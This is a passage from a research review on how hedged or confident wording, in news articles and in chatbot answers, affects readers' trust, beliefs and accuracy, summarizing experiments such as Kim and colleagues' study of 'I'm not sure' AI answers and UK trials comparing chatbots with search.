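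Whether readers believe the claim itself matters most for the accuracy of public beliefs, but fewer experiments measure it. Gustafson and Rice (2019) measured it in 2,247 Americans in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*. Each person read a simulated news article about new research on a threat to farmers, which involved climate change, the labeling of genetically modified food, or vibrating machinery. One version of each article expressed no uncertainty. The others mentioned gaps in knowledge, imprecise measurement, the need for more research, or disagreement among experts. People then rated how certain they were that the threat was real and how severe they thought it was.

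In the climate articles, mentioning expert disagreement lowered belief by 0.20 standard deviations compared with expressing no uncertainty. The other three kinds of uncertainty lowered it by 0.01 to 0.07, which was not statistically significant. For genetically modified food, belief was lowest when the article expressed no uncertainty, although the differences among the five versions were not significant overall. Participants could usually tell which kind of uncertainty their article had mentioned, so they had not simply missed the wording.

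With about 150 people per version of each article, the experiment could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. The results therefore rule out a large average effect of ordinary caveats in these articles, but not a small one, which could still matter if it applied to hundreds of millions of readers.

Gustafson and Rice's results probably differ from the large fall in trust that van der Bles and colleagues found because both the texts and the questions were different. Van der Bles and colleagues put a statement of uncertainty in a very short passage, where it stood out, and then asked whether the number it had called into question was reliable. Gustafson and Rice put their caveats in a full news article and asked about the threat itself. A chatbot's answer to a health question is usually closer in length to the article, although a one-line AI summary at the top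 of a search page is closer to the short passage.

### Two meta-analyses

Average effects also appear small across studies. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) pooled results from 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. They reported effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Acknowledging gaps in scientific knowledge raised credibility slightly (d = 0.09) but did not significantly affect attitudes. Disagreement among experts or studies made attitudes slightly less favorable (d = −0.12), as did technical uncertainty such as error ranges (d = −0.15), but neither significantly affected credibility.

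Even the largest of these effects, d = −0.15, is hard to see in individuals. If one person read a version with an error range and another read a version without it, the second would have the more favorable attitude about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

When the meta-analysis combined all kinds of uncertainty, credibility fell slightly for health topics (d = −0.08) but not for technology or the environment. It also counted beliefs and attitudes as a single outcome because few studies were available. But believing that a vaccine works is different from approving of it, and only the belief can be scored for accuracy.

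Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, looked only at trust in the source. Their meta-analysis of 28 studies found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies had null results. This is good evidence against a common reason for leaving uncertainty out, the fear that admitting it will reduce the audience's trust in the communicator. It is much weaker evidence about whether readers believe the claim, since a person can trust a source more for being open and still become less sure of what it reports.

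Many of the experiments were also poor tests of removing uncertainty. According to *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis*, KFi's (2026) summary of the review, 18 of the 28 had control texts that contained words such as "about" or "maybe". If both groups read hedged text, we should expect little difference between them. However, Dries and colleagues found the same null result in the seven studies without major problems of this kind, so hedged control texts probably don't fully explain it.

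Nearly all these experiments add uncertainty to a text, often as an extra sentence, whereas an AI summary removes it, often by deleting one word. Adding and removing uncertainty should have roughly opposite effects if readers respond only to the final wording, but a single "may" is easier to overlook than a sentence about disagreement among scientists. In their earlier survey of 48 experiments, *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice found that most of the negative effects came from portrayals of disagreement. An AI summary that leaves out a conflicting study may therefore change beliefs more than one that only drops a "may".

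### Readers who already agree or disagree

An average effect can be near zero because opposite reactions cancel out. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. They then had the participants read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not. Half the texts in each group also said the evidence was uncertain and explained why.

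The uncertainty made people trust the information and its source less when the evidence agreed with their existing beliefs, and more when it contradicted them. The pattern held whether or not people thought the vaccines were safe, and it appeared again in an experiment with 1,001 people about extreme weather. Dries and colleagues suggest that hedged evidence seems to support or contradict a person's beliefs less strongly.

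If that is right, removing hedges would raise trust among readers who already agree with a finding and lower it among those who doubt it. This complicates the hopeful argument, based on the arithmetic of belief accuracy, that firmer wording helps skeptics whose belief is too low. But Dries and colleagues also found that effects on trust seemed independent of effects on what people believed afterward, and that uncertainty did not polarize either. So a skeptic could trust an unhedged text less and still be persuaded by it.

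The earlier experiments by van der Bles and colleagues found no such dependence on prior beliefs, even for climate change and immigration. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in those experiments may not have been controversial enough, since prior beliefs had little effect on how much readers trusted them. The disagreement matters mainly for contested subjects, because few people have strong feelings about questions such as whether a particular supplement affects blood pressure.

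Readers' knowledge of the field may also matter. For *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) had Americans read journalism that presented brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or much more settled. They suggest that trust may depend on whether the scientists' uncertainty matches what knowledgeable readers will tolerate.

*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports three experiments, with 6,489 people in total, that compared labels for high, low and ambiguous quality of evidence with no label at all. People reacted more strongly to signs of low quality, possibly because they assume evidence is reasonably good unless told otherwise. If so, a summary that omits "high-quality evidence" would do little harm, but one that omits "low-quality evidence" would leave readers with the wrong impression when they most needed the warning.

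### Trust after a finding is reversed

Some drawbacks of unhedged wording may appear only later. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious statement in which a public health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no uncertainty. The others expressed uncertainty and either gave no reason for it or attributed it to imprecision or to incomplete data on patients. The participants then learned that new data had shown a link.

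People rated the authority's trustworthiness before and after the news. Trust held up better among those who had read a version with uncertainty, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to reduce trust. Most of the studies in the meta-analyses stop after the first message, so they would miss this advantage.

If an AI summary removes a hedge and the finding later fails, some readers may lose trust they would otherwise have kept. Scientific estimates change often enough for this to matter. Gartlehner and colleagues found this even for estimates with high evidence grades, although an estimate can shift without reversing. It is unclear whether readers would blame the chatbot or the scientists, because the participants in this experiment had only one source to blame.

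The experiment used a convenience sample and an invented statement from an authority, and the reversal came right after the statement. In ordinary life, months or years may pass before a reversal, and many readers will have forgotten whether the original claim was hedged. The experiment measured trust in the authority, not belief in the new finding, so it can't show whether the hedge helped people change their minds about the vaccine.

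### When cautious wording makes a study look better

Cautious wording can also increase a reader's acceptance of a weak study. Psychologists commonly describe nonexperimental studies in statistical terms rather than causal ones, such as "early math skills predict later achievement". Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, call this wording causally ambiguous because readers can take it to mean either a mere correlation or a cause.

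In one experiment, 142 people, mostly psychology faculty, postdocs and doctoral students, read two abstracts of hypothetical studies, one with causal wording and one with ambiguous wording. They rated the design and analysis 0.34 to 0.80 of a standard deviation higher when the wording was ambiguous. They also found the ambiguously worded studies at least as supportive of policy recommendations that made sense only if the relationship was causal.

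Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues propose that when a study's wording is ambiguous, readers still draw the causal conclusion but don't apply their usual standards for causal claims, such as asking whether the study ruled out other explanations. If they are right, an AI summary that changes "predicts" to "causes" could make an expert more critical, because it explicitly states the claim that the study can't support.

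The result is less secure than the effect sizes suggest, because more than half of the participants failed a check that asked how many of the abstracts had used explicitly causal language, and only 55 of the 142 met all the criteria set in advance. But many of the failures are informative. Fifty-three people thought both abstracts were explicitly causal, so even trained readers often took "predicts" to mean something close to "causes".

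Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues deliberately excluded laypeople, partly because earlier research suggested that the strength of a study's design has little effect on whether laypeople infer a cause. Any benefit of plain causal wording depends on the reader knowing what to be suspicious of. Someone asking a chatbot about diet and cancer may believe the causal version.

### A trial of press releases

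*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports the best experiment on adding caution to real science communication, though it did not test readers. The researchers worked with nine UK press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases about health research to four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for a correlation and "increases cancer risk" for an experiment. For another, they suggested a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and a control group received only an irrelevant synonym change.

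The researchers then examined 2,257 news items based on the releases. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of items where the researchers had tried to correct the release's wording and 52% where they had not, a small but statistically significant difference. The stories' main claims matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of items, respectively, which was not a significant difference. Caveats about cause and effect appeared in 15% of items when the researchers had suggested them for the release and 10% when they had not, which was also not significant.

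These figures probably understate the effect of cautious releases. Many releases in the control group were already well worded, and press offices rejected 24 of the 59 suggested changes to causal claims. Adams and colleagues also grouped the releases by their final wording. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did, and 32% of the time when it did not. Caveats appeared in 20% of news stories when the release included one, and in none when it did not. This comparison is not randomized, and offices that accept cautious wording may differ in other ways, but an effect is plausible because journalists are known to rely heavily on press releases.

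Cautious wording did not noticeably reduce coverage. About 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had tried to correct their claims. Attention on social media may work differently. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* that people share uncertain posts about research less often.

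The press-release trial measured the text of the news, not readers' beliefs, so it is unknown whether the 4-point improvement in headlines made anyone's beliefs more accurate. The trial supports the idea that cautious wording introduced early in a chain of writers can remain in the final text, and that human journalists will pass some of it on.

Earlier evidence had shown that readers interpret "causes" and "can cause" in much the same way, so Adams and colleagues counted both as strong in their trial. They counted "may", "might", "could", "linked" and "associated" as cautious. Changing "can cause" to "causes" may therefore have little effect on how readers understand a claim, even if a judge model rates the new wording as more certain. Changing "may cause" to "can cause" could affect readers more than the small difference in wording suggests.

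### What short texts and rating scales leave out

These effects are hard to convert into changes in belief. If the credibility scale used by Peters and colleagues were a straight line from 0 to 100% probability, the 0.14-point effect of hedging would equal 3.5 percentage points. But one reader may choose "very credible" for a claim they think is 70% likely, while another may choose it only for a claim they think is 95% likely. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for these readers without knowing the probabilities they had in mind.

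Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication (2026)* found 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. Some assess a person's general tolerance of uncertainty, which a change in wording would hardly affect. Even ratings of how broadly a claim applies are ambiguous, because a person who says that "statins reduce the risk" applies to all people may believe that statins work for everyone, or may only be reporting what the sentence seems to mean. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their questions did not fully separate these two possibilities.

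One-sentence texts could make the effect of a hedge look too large or too small. People may pay unusual attention to a "might" when they have nothing else to read, especially since each participant saw hedged and unhedged findings one after another. In a long answer, the same word would compete for attention with numbers, advice and the reader's own worries. But a long answer can also drop a dozen hedges and every caveat at once, and the combined effect of its confident tone may be larger than the sum of the separate effects, so any estimate scaled up from a single hedge would be a guess.

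Nearly all the experiments also measured reactions to a single text immediately after people had read it. Gustafson and Rice warn that repeated exposure to the same kind of wording could have larger and more lasting effects than one article. The effects could also be smaller if people get used to a confident style and start to discount it. That adjustment would depend on who they think is speaking, and the texts in these experiments were attributed to a newspaper, a health authority or no particular source.

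## Experiments on readers of confident and hedged AI answers

A hedge may affect people differently in a chatbot's answer than in a newspaper, because people have their own ideas about how reliable machines are. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on hedges in AI answers with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. Kim and colleagues had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot.

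In one group, the AI's answers all began with "Yes" or "No". In the other two AI groups, a random half of the answers began with an expression of doubt instead. One group saw first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
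|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") lowered agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9, both statistically significant differences. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. But the two groups shown doubtful answers did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person doubt works better. Within the impersonal group, participants agreed with 84.7% of the answers that expressed no doubt and 70.9% of those that did, a larger gap than in the first-person group (79.5% and 73.4%).

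### Why doubt made people more accurate

Kim and colleagues added doubt to the AI's answers at random, so participants could not use it to tell which answers were wrong. The doubt still raised participants' accuracy because the AI was right no more than half the time, and people who had never seen its answers did best. Almost anything that makes people rely less on an AI this inaccurate will help them.

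A more accurate AI could reverse the result. In the first-person group, when the AI was right, participants answered correctly 92.2% of the time after a plain answer and 89.2% after a doubtful one, a loss of 3.0 points. When the AI was wrong, doubt raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. If the AI is right with probability a, the loss and the gain balance when

3.0a = 8.4(1 − a),

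which gives a value for a of about 0.74. For impersonal doubt, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, so the balance comes at about 0.57. If these figures held generally, random doubt would make people less accurate whenever the AI was right more often than that, as current models probably are on many health questions.

These thresholds are rough, because the analysis was exploratory and its margins of error are wide. When Kim and colleagues compared whole groups instead, they saw no loss of accuracy on the questions the AI got right. But the calculation shows why a result from an AI that is wrong half the time can't justify adding "I'm not sure" to every answer.

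Hedging also led people to check the AI's answers. In the first-person group, participants searched the web for 34% of the questions with hedged answers and 23% of those with unhedged ones. One participant explained, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google". Others discounted the hedging, suggesting it was meant to avoid liability or to make the system seem more human.

### How reliable an AI answer seems

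People tend to think AI answers are more reliable than they are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer, which participants could not see.

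When the models explained their answers in their usual style, participants overestimated how accurate the answers were. For GPT-3.5, participants' estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models correctly answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions and 63% of the trivia questions. A participant who expected a chatbot to perform about as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy.

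That can't explain why participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations didn't convey.

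In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations from a bare statement of about nine words to more than a hundred words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was right. This complicates efforts to restore lost caveats, since the research agents that overstated their sources least also wrote longer reports. Extra length might make a report seem more reliable even when the added words describe its weaknesses, though none of these experiments tested an explanation lengthened by caveats alone.

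People may also judge a machine to be more confident than a person who behaves identically. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had people watch another participant or a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The two were equally accurate and equally fast. On a scale from 0 to 100, observers rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7.

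The difference also appeared when the agents answered general-knowledge questions and when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm". It shrank when the agents judged emotions. In the last experiment, people first watched one algorithm perform well and another perform badly. When the two later performed equally well, people still thought the one with the better record was more confident. Colombatto and Fleming conclude that people see confidence in machines partly because they expect them to be accurate.

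None of these agents wrote anything, so the study doesn't show how confident AI text seems. If the same bias applies to text, readers could take "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as firmer from a chatbot than from a journalist, and dropping the hedge would matter more. The researchers planned the experiments between 2022 and 2024, and people who have since caught chatbots making mistakes may expect less of them. The gap also narrowed as people watched the agents longer.

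### Whether more certainty always persuades more

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured beliefs more directly. Its 304 participants rated claims on a slider from 0 to 100%, read an AI answer, and rated the claims again. Half the claims were factual, such as the location of the 2016 Olympics, and the rest were opinions from an online debating forum. The AI was always right on the factual claims.

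The answers came in three tones. Hedged answers used phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "It is not clear", and emphatic ones used phrases such as "undoubtedly" or "I can confidently say". Answers in the third tone, which Wu and colleagues call medium confidence, used neither kind of phrase and were written in the language model's default style. Each answer had one version with little detail and another with more facts, statistics and citations.

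Beliefs moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged answer, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. The odds of changing sides were about twice as high after plain answers as after hedged ones, but emphatic answers did not significantly increase them. More detail increased both the shift in belief and the odds of changing sides, so the most persuasive answers were detailed and plain.

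Removing a hedge strengthened an answer's effect on belief, but adding "undoubtedly" appeared to weaken it, which is evidence that more certainty does not always persuade more. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may make an answer less persuasive. The evidence for the drop from plain to emphatic is weaker than the evidence for the rise from hedged to plain, because they compared each tone with the hedged one and did not report a direct test between plain and emphatic.

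These results and those of Steyvers and colleagues can both be right. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer when the explanation said "I am sure" than when it said "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when it said "I am not sure". But "somewhat sure" is also a hedge, and the study did not compare "I am sure" with the same explanation without any comment on certainty.

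For AI summaries, the difference between hedged and plain text matters most. A model that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" removes a hedge without adding an emphatic word, and this is the kind of change that increased persuasion. Readers who are suspicious of a chatbot that announces its certainty may not be suspicious of a plain present-tense sentence. Participants reported that plain answers influenced them about as much as emphatic ones did (63 and 62 out of 100), and that hedged answers influenced them less (57).

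The 5-point difference between hedged and plain answers is one of the few estimates of how much a hedge from an AI shifts the probability readers state. It probably overstates the effect of a single "may", because an answer that opens with "I'm not sure" is hard to miss. But the gaps between tones were larger among people with weak initial beliefs, and most people probably have weak beliefs about a particular supplement or screening test.

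The AI in this experiment was always right about the facts, so participants who moved further toward its answers moved closer to the truth. The share of factual claims that people judged correctly rose from 63% to 80% after they saw the AI's answers. Hedging a true answer reduces that improvement, an effect that the experiment by Kim and colleagues was poorly suited to detect because its AI was unreliable.

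The belief measure is noisy for two reasons. Participants could not set the slider to exactly 50%, so those who had no idea whether a claim was true had to lean one way. In nearly 10% of trials, participants also misread which side the AI was on, about equally often for all three tones.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

The most accurate answer to many scientific questions is that nobody knows yet. An AI that answers everything could make people less willing to leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI.

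The researchers wanted to measure misplaced deference to AI rather than sensible reliance on good advice, so they chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong. Stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly, but all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest one, which asked what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

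In one experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with access to it declined 3%. The table shows the three larger experiments, in which some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. All figures in the table are percentages of questions.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
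|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice, no money | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Optional advice, money | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Optional advice with reminders of the rules, no money | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Optional advice with reminders of the rules, money | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Automatic advice, no money | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Automatic advice, money | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it, so people must have given up some answers they would have got right. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as an AI summary does at the top of a search page.

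Only the first of these three experiments measured confidence, and its results are the most relevant to belief accuracy. Without the AI or any money at stake, participants' confidence in their answers averaged 29.6 out of 100 and they were right 28% of the time, so their confidence was about right on average. With the AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%, widening the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 2 points to 66.

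Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their data fit a simpler explanation equally well: people believed the AI. With equal rewards and penalties, answering makes money on average whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and participants with the AI and money at stake reported average confidence of 73.5. If that was their real confidence, they were right to answer, and their mistake was to trust the advice. Based on the shares of right and wrong answers, people lost about 1.3 cents per question without the AI and about 6.4 cents with it.

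If people answer because they trust the AI too much, accurate information about its reliability should help, but if the mere presence of an answer lowers their standards, that information may not. Money made participants with access to the AI consult it less often and answer more accurately, so they could resist its advice to some extent. They still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without the AI.

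These experiments varied whether people had an AI, not how certain it sounded. No group saw the same wrong answers with hedges, so the results can't show how much harm hedging would have prevented. The accuracy figures also come from tests in which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. A summary that turns "may reduce" into "reduces" usually gets the direction of the finding right, so there is no reason to expect it to cut readers' accuracy by two-thirds. A fall in "I don't know" answers is more likely to occur with science questions too, but Marcoccia and colleagues note that this effect has not been tested with an AI that is usually right.

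### Making the wording match the chance of error

Expressions of doubt are most useful on the answers most likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an AI that expressed doubt this way, using ratings they had already collected. People had rated answers in which the AI said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the probability the model had assigned. For the simulation, the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match that probability, with "not sure" for low probabilities and "sure" for high ones.

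In this subset, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the usual explanations. No participant used a system that worked this way throughout. In practice, the benefit could be larger if people learned over time that the wording was informative, or smaller if they stopped noticing it.

The matched wording did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time and were right only 33% of the time when they chose another. A warning that an answer is probably wrong does little to help people find the right one. Accuracy did rise in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where participants could search the web. But a warning can make a belief more accurate even when it can't improve a decision. If a claim has even odds of being true, someone who lowers their confidence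 in it from 90% to 50% improves their expected Brier score without learning anything more about the claim.

AI systems can also show uncertainty with charts, numbers or highlighting. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chart of the uncertainty in an AI's estimates of house prices made people slow down and think more analytically, and another in which showing a system's confidence as a number improved performance. Other researchers have highlighted the uncertain parts of AI-written code and search answers. Highlighting would suit a science summary, where one sentence may rest on a large trial and the next on a guess. Numbers may also reduce trust less than words do, if the results for numerical ranges in news about statistics also hold for chatbots.

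The results of Kim and colleagues show little sign that marking only some AI answers as doubtful makes the unmarked ones look safer than they are. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people in the group that saw impersonal expressions of doubt on other answers were right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as the 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. In the group that saw doubt expressed in the first person, the figure was 43.6%, so doubt about some answers may have made people more careful with the others. These comparisons are only approximate because the figures come from separate statistical models.

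First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company a reason to avoid such wording. Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research, and they recommend that developers test their wording on users before release. They also warn that someone could add expressions of doubt to make false claims more persuasive.

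### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the evidence

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so they concern hedges about whether the AI's answer is correct, not hedges about how strong the scientific evidence is. A reader who doubts the AI's answer should look it up, but when the evidence is weak, a search will at best confirm that the question is open.

The impersonal doubt in the experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to an evidential hedge. When the researchers asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 51.5% of the impersonal group mentioned conflicting or unreliable information or the difficulty of the question, compared with 41.3% of the first-person group. Only 7.4% of the impersonal group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 20.7% of the first-person group. The small change in wording therefore led some people to attribute the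 uncertainty to the evidence instead of the AI, but many in both groups did not make the distinction.

Impersonal doubt lowered agreement by 14 points between answers within the same group, which suggests that people respond to something like an evidential hedge from an AI. But this result is a poor guide to what happens when a summary loses a "may", because the phrase expressing doubt replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, and participants saw answers with and without it side by side. In the ratings by Peters and colleagues, a hedge inside a single-sentence finding made much less difference.

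The same distinction limits how well displays of uncertainty can remedy certainty inflation. Steyvers and colleagues used the models' estimates of the probability that an answer was correct. For a question about a supplement, a model could be 95% sure that it has reported a small trial accurately, while the trial puts the odds that the supplement works at little better than even. If the answer reads "the supplement reduces blood pressure" and carries a label of 95%, a reader could easily take the number as the chance that the supplement works. To avoid this, a display would have to rate the evidence separately, as GRADE does, but few of the questions in these experiments would have needed such a rating.

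## Trials comparing chatbot use with search or no help

A chatbot answer that overstates a finding can still leave people better informed than they would be without it. To test this, researchers have randomly assigned some people to use a chatbot and others to use a search engine, read a fixed text or get no help. The results differ by task, and none of the trials tested what people believe about tentative scientific findings.

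### Political facts

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the most direct comparison with search, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 UK residents to rate their agreement with 16 statements, half of them true, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

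Researching a topic made beliefs more accurate in both groups. In the statistical model, it widened the gap between agreement with true and false statements by 0.26, and the difference between chatbot and search was only 0.02. The chatbot group finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search group.

The words "as effectively" in the title are stronger than these data support. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that differences of up to 0.05 in either direction were negligible. Showing that the two methods were equivalent would require the whole interval around the estimate to lie within that range, but it ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about 30% less effective than search to about two-thirds more effective.

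The search group also represents an older way of looking things up. Most search engines now put AI summaries above their links, so many people who search instead of asking a chatbot still get part of their answer from AI. Most chatbots also now search the web. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that their trial didn't capture these changes.

The study is also a useful template for estimating effects on a whole population, because it paired the trial with a survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 election. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, or 13% of eligible voters. The survey shows how many people were exposed, and the trial shows the effect on each of them compared with search. A similar study of science would measure how many people ask chatbots health or science questions, and test how the answers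 affect their beliefs about those subjects.

Both parts of such an estimate need care. When the same survey asked which sources people had used for political information, only 9% picked AI chatbots, so the size of the exposed group depended on how the question was worded. The trial also had people research assigned topics for much longer than it takes to read one answer. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, lists the short sessions and the lack of long-term tracking among the study's limits.

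### Medical scenarios

Chatbots did worse in a trial of medical self-assessment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a persistent headache, and asked what kind of care each scenario called for and which conditions might be responsible. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

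When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users managed it, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, from staying home to calling an ambulance. About 43% of all those choices were right.

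Much of the loss happened during the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that the person's first message left out important details in 16 of them. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, but many participants left it out of their answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, 34% of them correct, and participants listed 1.33, 39% of them correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

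These models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But the old models already did well when they had the full scenario, so more knowledge alone may not help much, while a chatbot that asks for missing details might help. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred such a chatbot to the standard model it was built from, but the comparison didn't measure whether they reached the right conclusion.

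The two British trials probably had different results because their tasks differed. People checking a political claim can type it in almost word for word, while people with symptoms have to work out which details matter. A question such as "Does vitamin D prevent colds?" is more like the first task, so the trial by Bean and colleagues may understate how well people learn about scientific findings from chatbots.

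### Photographs with false captions

Neither British trial had a group that got no help. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included such a group, with 4,282 participants in the United States, India and Singapore. They judged real photographs with captions that misrepresented them. One showed a 2020 parade of Trump supporters in Amish Ohio, with a caption claiming that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered in Pennsylvania in 2024.

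One group got links to sources and another read a fact-check. A third talked with a chatbot that asked questions about the image, the caption and the source before giving a verdict. The control group saw unrelated news. The table shows each group's difference from the control group on five-point scales, pooled across the countries. "Discernment" is how well people's ratings matched whether the claims were true or false. The last column shows how discernment changed over the following week, compared with the control group.

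| Help given | Discernment | Willingness to share false claims | Confidence in own judgment | Change in discernment after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.004 | −0.155 | −0.032 | +0.017 |
| Written fact-check | +0.017 | −0.141 | −0.048 | −0.014 |
| Chatbot | +0.073 | −0.158 | −0.028 | −0.100 |

Only the chatbot significantly improved discernment, and the gain was tiny. A randomly chosen chatbot user would score better than a randomly chosen person who had no help about 53% of the time. All three kinds of help reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about the same amount.

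The trial doesn't establish that a chatbot works better than a written explanation, because Jaidka and colleagues compared each kind of help only with the control group. In Singapore, the written fact-check did nearly as well as the chatbot (+0.093 and +0.106, both significant). It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better discernment. They describe all six items as fake news in one place but give a scoring rule for true items in another. If most were false, people could have improved their scores just by becoming more suspicious of everything.

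Overall, no kind of help changed confidence significantly. In India, chatbot users became 0.11 of a point less confident than the control group. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that seeing evidence against a claim made people appropriately less certain. But this was the only significant result among nine comparisons within countries, and the chance of at least one significant result arising by luck was roughly one in three.

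Chatbots can raise people's confidence. Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 894 people in the United States and India got political information either from a chatbot or as a list with the same content. The chatbot users were more confident and thought they had learned more, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. That chatbot summarized information, while the fact-checking chatbot challenged a claim. People who ask about a study usually want something closer to a summary.

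### Trials on health attitudes and intentions

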